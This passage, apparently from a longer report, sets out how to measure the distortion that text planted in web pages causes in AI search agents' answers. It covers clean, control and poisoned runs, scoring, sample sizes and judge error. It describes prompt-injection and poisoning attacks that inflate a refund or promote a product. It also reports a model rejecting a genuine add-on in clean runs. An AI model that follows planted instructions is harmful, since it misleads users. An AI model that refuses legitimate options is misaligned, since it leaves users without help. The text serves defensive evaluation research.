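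The benchmark by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues comes closer to measuring this distortion, because its attacks corrupt the task in progress instead of replacing it. In one case, a buyer tries to raise a refund from $899.99, the amount in the platform's records, to $1,074.99. The planted text can be an instruction to issue the larger refund, a false policy or a bare claim that the authorised total is $1,074.99. Without a defence, such instructions succeeded in 15.0% of runs on average, and false statements about the current situation in 18.6%. A defence that removes suspicious text cut the rates to 2.4% and 12.1%, a gap that an average over all the attacks would have mostly hidden.

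In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm is in free text, such as the body of an email, and a language model judges whether the text contains the planted falsehood. But the scorers take this text from the log of tool calls, so they don't cover answers that appear only on the user's screen. The definition of an attack also leaves out most fake reviews, because planted text counts only when the user's request determines the correct decision or names the record that settles it. Someone looking for a good scuba centre can rarely name such a record.

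Some tests check the final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public Gray Swan competition with 41 scenarios. The organisers checked both the tool calls and the visible answer in 32 scenarios, only the tool calls in seven, and only the answer in two. The judge of the answer always checked whether the agent had concealed the planted instruction and the harmful action. This mainly measures whether the agent fails to mention an action, but a similar check would work for distorted answers.

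#### Benchmarks that score the answer itself

In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored final answers for misinformation, bias and hidden advertising, as well as for planted instructions and harmful output. They added one unreliable page to real search results in each of 300 cases, and a language model judged the answer against a checklist written for that case. Its judgments matched people's more than 95% of the time.

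The test set includes a case only if the page produced the intended harm with a baseline agent and the same agent avoided that harm without the page. This filter removes unworkable tests, but it also selects for successful attacks. The highest success rate, 90.5% with GPT-4.1 mini, is therefore useful for comparing systems on these cases but is weak evidence of how often an unreliable page misleads a user.

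Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question had one clean run, six kinds of poisoned run and a reference answer checked against authoritative sources. A judge recorded whether the answer recommended the attacker's product. The share of poisoned runs in which it did ranged from 0.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. The judge also rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the answer had moved from the reference toward the attacker's goal.

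The movement score detected distortions that the count of recommendations missed. When the planted pages cited each other to create false authority, 15.0% of the answers that did not recommend the product still moved at least 0.3 toward it compared with the clean answer. Some of that movement was chance. Hidden instructions almost never worked, and the average movement was slightly away from the product, but 2.5% of answers still moved that far toward it. This is a rough estimate of how often an answer shifts this much without any real influence.

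### Building the comparison

A fuller measurement would take the clean baseline and the reading of answers from these benchmarks and add controls they lack. Its basic unit is one question, put to the same system under four conditions:

- clean runs, with nothing added;
- a second batch of clean runs, which can differ from the first batch only by chance;
- control runs, with harmless text of the same length, format and position as the planted text;
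- poisoned runs, with the planted text.

The two clean batches show how much answers vary without planted text. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls such a comparison a null test and pairs it with positive controls, in which the experimenter knows that an effect exists. For planted text, a positive control could be a falsehood that changed the same model's answers in earlier tests. If the measurement finds an effect between two clean batches, or finds none in the positive control, the set-up is faulty.

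The control runs separate the effect of what the planted text says from the effect of adding any text at all. In an invented example, a known side effect of a medicine appears in 80% of clean answers, 65% of control answers and 40% of poisoned answers. Of the 40 percentage points lost, 15 come from adding text, which may push out a genuine passage, and 25 come from what the planted text says. Planting causes both losses, but a better answering model might fix only the 25-point loss. The 15-point loss may require changes to retrieval.

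The harmless control text has to be about the same subject as the planted text, or the retriever may not fetch it. The number of sources also has to match, so three planted pages need three different harmless pages. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one page and 77% with three seemingly independent pages, while adding copies of the same page barely raised the rate.

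#### Logging exposure

The experimenter should save everything the answering model receives and record exposure and uptake separately, as in the tests of deep-research agents.

Dropping the unexposed runs from only one side would bias the comparison. A search that retrieves an editable forum page may also retrieve weaker sources, which could make the answers worse even without planted text. The effect on users is the difference between all poisoned runs and all clean runs. To isolate what happens after exposure, the experimenter can compare exposed runs with clean runs that retrieved the unaltered version of the same page, or put the planted text into every poisoned input. Chen and colleagues forced their planted pages into the top results, so their rates don't reflect how hard it is for such a page to rank that high.

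### What to record in each answer

Planted text can distort an answer in several ways at once, and one score would blur them together.

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| False fact | Whether the answer endorses the claim, reports it as disputed, rejects it or does not mention it |
| Omission | Which facts from a list written in advance are present |
| Stance | The position on a fixed scale, rated without knowing which runs were poisoned |
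| Rank | Which items the answer recommends, and in what order |
| Citation | Whether the answer cites the planted page, and whether each cited page supports the sentence |
| Warning | Whether the answer expresses doubt, about which claim, and how early |
| Refusal | Whether the answer declines to help or rejects something genuine |

Measurements need to account for refusals, because a system can avoid every planted claim by saying nothing useful. Russinovich requires every defended model to pass a check that it has not stopped acting. In a side test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted a fake add-on for the agent software OpenClaw. But in eight of ten clean runs, it also rejected OpenClaw or the option of using an add-on with it, although both were genuine.

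For omissions, the experimenter compares how often each listed fact appears. If *c*ᵢ is the share of clean runs that contain fact *i* and *p*ᵢ is the share of poisoned runs, the average loss over *n* listed facts is

(1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).

A fact that appears in half of the clean runs and half of the poisoned ones adds nothing to this score. The real deadline in Gibney's email test appeared in all ten clean summaries and none of the poisoned ones, so it would add the maximum of 1/*n*.

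A numerical measure such as the polarization score can rate the stance of many answers with little effort, but people should rate a sample to confirm that the measure tracks position rather than tone.

#### Measuring changes in rank

For ranked lists, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, use three measures. The Jaccard index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items in both lists together. Rank-one agreement is 1 if both lists put the same item first and 0 otherwise. Rank-biased overlap compares the lists at every depth, with more weight on the top. If *A*_d is the share of the first *d* items that the lists have in common, then for long lists it is

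RBO = (1 − *p*) Σ *p*^(d−1) *A*_d, with *p* = 0.7.

Suppose a clean answer recommends A, B and C, in that order, and a poisoned answer recommends B, A and C. The Jaccard index is 1 because the items are the same, so it misses a change that would matter a great deal to a seller who wants to come first. Rank-one agreement is 0, and rank-biased overlap is 0.70. Swapping the last two items instead would give a rank-biased overlap of 0.895.

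Citation counts are a poor substitute for these measures. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that pairs of ChatGPT answers with the same search query and the same cited sites had an average rank-biased overlap of only 0.82, so a page can gain citations without its product moving up the list.

#### Warnings and severity

An answer that repeats a false claim with a clear warning does less damage than one that repeats it confidently. The warning has to be about the planted claim, because many health answers end with advice to see a doctor regardless. Comparing warnings in poisoned and clean runs shows whether the system detected a problem. Asking the model to check its own answer is unlikely to be enough. In tests by Chen and colleagues, when attacks involving consumer technology succeeded, models rated the credibility of their own answers 0.31 points higher than a separate judge did, on a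 scale from 0 to 1.

Severity weights account for the fact that a wrong dose is more harmful than a wrong restaurant. If the rate of outcome *k* exceeds its clean rate by *r*_k, and the outcome has weight *s*_k, the expected harm per answer is Σ *r*_k *s*_k. Suppose a wrong restaurant has a weight of 1 and a wrong dose a weight of 100. A system that gets 20% of restaurants and 0.5% of doses wrong scores 0.70. A system that gets 5% of restaurants and 1% of doses wrong scores 1.05, which is worse, even though far fewer of its answers are distorted.

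The weights are value judgements, and a different set could reverse that order. Researchers should choose them before seeing the results, explain them, and publish the unweighted rates as well. It is reasonable to give an error a high weight if it could cause serious or irreversible harm, or if the reader is unlikely to notice it before acting on it.

### Choosing a reference answer

When a question has a documented answer, such as an invoice total or a product's price, the experimenter can check the poisoned answer against the source. Recommendations and disputed questions need more care, because the clean answer may itself be biased, incomplete or wrong.

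Clean runs can still show whether planted text changed the answer, but because they vary, a poisoned answer should be compared with all of them rather than with one that looks typical. If a brand comes first in six of ten clean runs and second in the rest, a poisoned answer that puts it second is not evidence that the planted text had an effect.

To study separately whether the answers became worse, researchers can have people collect the relevant evidence and the main positions before the test, then list the points a good answer should cover. Raters apply the list to clean and poisoned answers in random order, without knowing which is which. For a disputed policy, the raters should include supporters and opponents. If both groups find the poisoned answers less faithful to the evidence, the planted text probably did harm. If each group prefers the answers that favour its own side, the experiment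 has measured influence but hasn't shown damage, and researchers should report this.

Another baseline is the answer a model gives without search. Dong and colleagues found that turning on search changed a model's yes-or-no position on 46 of 1,000 health questions, often toward accepting risky or unproven treatments. This measures the influence of everything the search returned, most of which nobody planted. Some positions would probably also change between two identical runs, so the effect of search may be smaller than 46 in 1,000.

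### How many runs a comparison needs

AI search gives different answers to the same question. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with 50 runs for each prompt, service and country. Two runs of the same request named different first items 32% of the time. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that many differences in how often AI search cites various websites were small enough to be due to chance.

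Suppose a brand appears in 10% of clean runs and 25% of poisoned ones. With 20 runs of each kind, the typical result is two appearances against five. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, gives *p* = 0.41. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8 to +38 percentage points, so the planted text could have made the brand appear slightly less often or much more often.

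The usual approximation for the number of runs needed in each arm (clean or poisoned) is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*_c(1 − *p*_c) + *p*_p(1 − *p*_p)] ÷ (*p*_p − *p*_c)².

Here *p*_c and *p*_p are the clean and poisoned rates, *z*₁ = 1.96 sets the two-sided 5% significance level, and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is

*n* = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 97.

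With only 20 runs per arm, the power is about 25%, so about three out of four such experiments would miss a real effect of this size. Rarer outcomes need many more runs, such as about 770 per arm to detect a rise from 1% to 3%. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses this type of approximation and runs a simulation when the approximation does not apply.

Marketing advice often suggests far fewer runs. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) recommends at least seven runs per prompt per day, because the standard error of a brand's estimated rate of appearance then falls below 0.10. That may be enough to tell a brand that appears often from one that hardly appears. But if the clean and poisoned rates each have a standard error of 0.10, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

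Tests with markers need far fewer runs than tests on real brands because a marker almost never appears in a clean run. If the marker's true rate in poisoned runs is 15%, ten of those runs have an 80% chance of producing at least one appearance. This helps explain why so many experiments use invented products.

Recording several outcomes also increases the number of false alarms. With six independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. Researchers can name one main outcome in advance or apply a correction such as Holm's, which sets stricter limits for the smallest *p*-values.

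#### Why runs of one question belong together

The figure of 97 assumes that every run is independent evidence about planted text in general. Repeated runs of one question are not independent, because they share its wording, its competing pages and whatever makes it easy or hard to influence. A hundred runs of a question about wireless earbuds provide a lot of evidence about that question but almost none about questions on scuba centres.

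Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences between prompts accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in answer stability. Topic, service and country together explained less than 5%. They advise anyone testing an intervention to use many prompts and measure each one before and after the intervention.

For each question, take the poisoned rate minus the clean rate, and average these differences over *Q* questions. If each question has *m* runs per arm, the variance of that average is

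(τ² + *W*/*m*) ÷ *Q*,

where τ² is the variance of the true effect between questions and *W* is the random variation within a question, added up over the two arms. Extra runs shrink only *W*/*m*. Extra questions shrink both parts.

To continue the example, suppose the brand appears in 10% of clean runs for every question. The planted text raises this to 70% for a quarter of the questions and has no effect on the rest, so the average is again 25%. Then τ² = 0.0675 and *W* = 0.21. The table shows the true standard error of the estimated effect with 100 runs per arm.

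| Questions | Runs per question in each arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.3 points |
| 20 | 5 | 7.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 9.4 points |
| 5 | 20 | 12.5 points |

A researcher who treated all the runs as independent would report a standard error of 5.3 points in every row, which is 44% too small for ten questions and 58% too small for five. Such errors seem to be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With ten runs per question, reaching 80% power in this example would take 31 questions, or 310 runs per arm instead of 97.

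A large number of responses can hide this problem. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports 41,455 model responses but notes that they were sampled repeatedly from only 44 distinct prompts. None of the 14,613 responses from Anthropic's models contained a successful attack. If those responses were independent, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 0.02%. But the prompts cover only four attack scenarios, so the results provide little evidence about others.

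*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied the usual remedies to language-model evaluation by comparing conditions on the same questions and calculating standard errors by group. A simple method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each chosen question and its paraphrases together, recalculates the average effect, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

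### Errors in the scoring

A program can search thousands of answers for a brand name, but it will miss misspellings and descriptions such as "the Danish firm above". It also can't tell a recommendation from a warning, so one of GPT-4's correct answers counted as a success for *PoisonedRAG*. A language model can extract the listed items and merge different names for the same one. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did this, people who checked 180 answers found no mistakes in the first item and mistakes affecting the full list in 1.1%. Failing to merge two names for the same product makes answers look less stable than they are, while merging two different products makes them look more stable.

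False claims are harder to match than names because they can appear in completely different words. A similarity score allows for rewording but needs a cut-off. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) uses 0.7. The researchers call this value conventional rather than principled, so they checked whether other values would change their conclusions. They also compared their keyword detector with a model acting as judge.

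Model judges make mistakes too. A judge's sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of distorted answers that it flags, and its specificity *q*₀ is the share of undistorted answers that it passes. As Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains, if the true rate is θ, the judge will on average report

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Suppose planted text raises the true rate from 5% to 20%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It will report 13.5% and 24%, so the effect shrinks from 15 points to 10.5. Detecting it with 80% power then takes 213 runs per arm instead of 73, before any allowance for grouping. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

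θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the example, (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 recovers the true 20%. The denominator is Youden's *J*, which measures the judge's quality. When *J* is close to 0, small errors in the estimates of *q*₀ and *q*₁ cause large errors in the result.

The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on clean and poisoned answers, which may not be true. Suppose a model never believes the planted claim but often mentions it to reject it, and the judge mistakes some of these rejections for endorsements. The judge wrongly flags 5% of clean answers and 20% of poisoned ones, so the raw scores show an effect of 15 points where none exists. If the researcher corrects both arms using the 95% specificity from the clean answers and a sensitivity of 80%, the false effect grows to 20 points.

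Fiedler found a similar failure when comparing two models on biology questions. One judge's *J* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In experiments on planted text, people should therefore label samples of clean and poisoned answers separately, including answers the judge did not flag.

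A high rate of agreement with people doesn't show that a judge can detect distortion, because if 5% of answers are distorted, a judge that never flags anything still agrees with people 95% of the time. Using one model in several roles is another risk. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to write the planted pages and judge the answers, and also tested it. They acknowledge this, and found perfect agreement with a judge from another company on a sample. The choice of scorer alone can also change the reported success rate. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, average attack success was 19.6% when scored by a model judge and 15.4% when scored by fixed rules.

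### When the service changes between runs

A comparison is also unreliable if the clean and poisoned runs took place months apart, because companies update models and indexes without notice and other people keep publishing pages. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), one audit found that the pages behind Google's AI Overviews overlapped by 18% across two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, between 9% and 28% of decisions in that audit changed between repeated runs.

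In a laboratory or with replayed searches, the experimenter can alternate clean and poisoned runs in random order, so that any change affects both equally. This is impossible on the live web, where everyone who searches after publication may get the planted page. The alternative is to track a similar subject for which nobody has planted anything. If *T* is the rate for the planted subject and *C* the rate for the comparison subject, the estimated effect is

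(*T*_after − *T*_before) − (*C*_after − *C*_before).

If a promoted brand rises from 10% to 25% while a similar brand rises from 10% to 18%, the estimated effect of the planted text is 7 points, the difference between increases of 15 and 8 points. The method assumes that both brands would have changed by the same amount without the planted text. Measuring several comparison brands many times before the text is published makes this assumption easier to check.

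### What each design can estimate

No single design covers everything from a page's publication to the distorted answer.

| Design | Exposure | Effect on the answer | How often users are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with fixed documents, as used by Zou and colleagues | For the experiment's own document store only | Yes, with full controls | No |
| Replayed search, as used for the Reddit snippets and by Chen and colleagues | Whether a search finds an existing page, unless the researchers force the placement | Yes, if they can intercept the system's searches | No |
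| Live-web test, as used by Liu and colleagues | Only together with uptake, since outsiders see just the finished answer | Yes, with markers or comparison subjects | No, because the planted subjects are deliberately obscure |
| Audit of text that others planted, as in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* and NPR's test | Partly, through citations | Rarely, because there is no clean run | Partly, through how common planted text is and how often chosen questions fail |

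The company that runs a service could fill most of these gaps. It can log what its model receives, sample real questions, and answer each one again without a suspect page. Dong and colleagues excluded closed commercial agents because the method has to intercept an agent's search tool, but they point out that the companies' own testers could use the method.

Any published test should give at least these figures:

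- the number of questions, the number of runs per question in each arm, how the researchers chose the questions, and how many they discarded;
- the dates and the version of the model or service;
- exposure and uptake separately, or a statement that the researchers forced or could not observe exposure;
- the rate of each outcome in clean, control and poisoned runs, with the difference and a confidence interval calculated by question;
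- the share of distorted answers that contain a specific warning, and the share of clean and poisoned runs that end in a refusal;
- the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, checked by people separately for clean and poisoned answers;
- any severity weights, alongside the unweighted rates.
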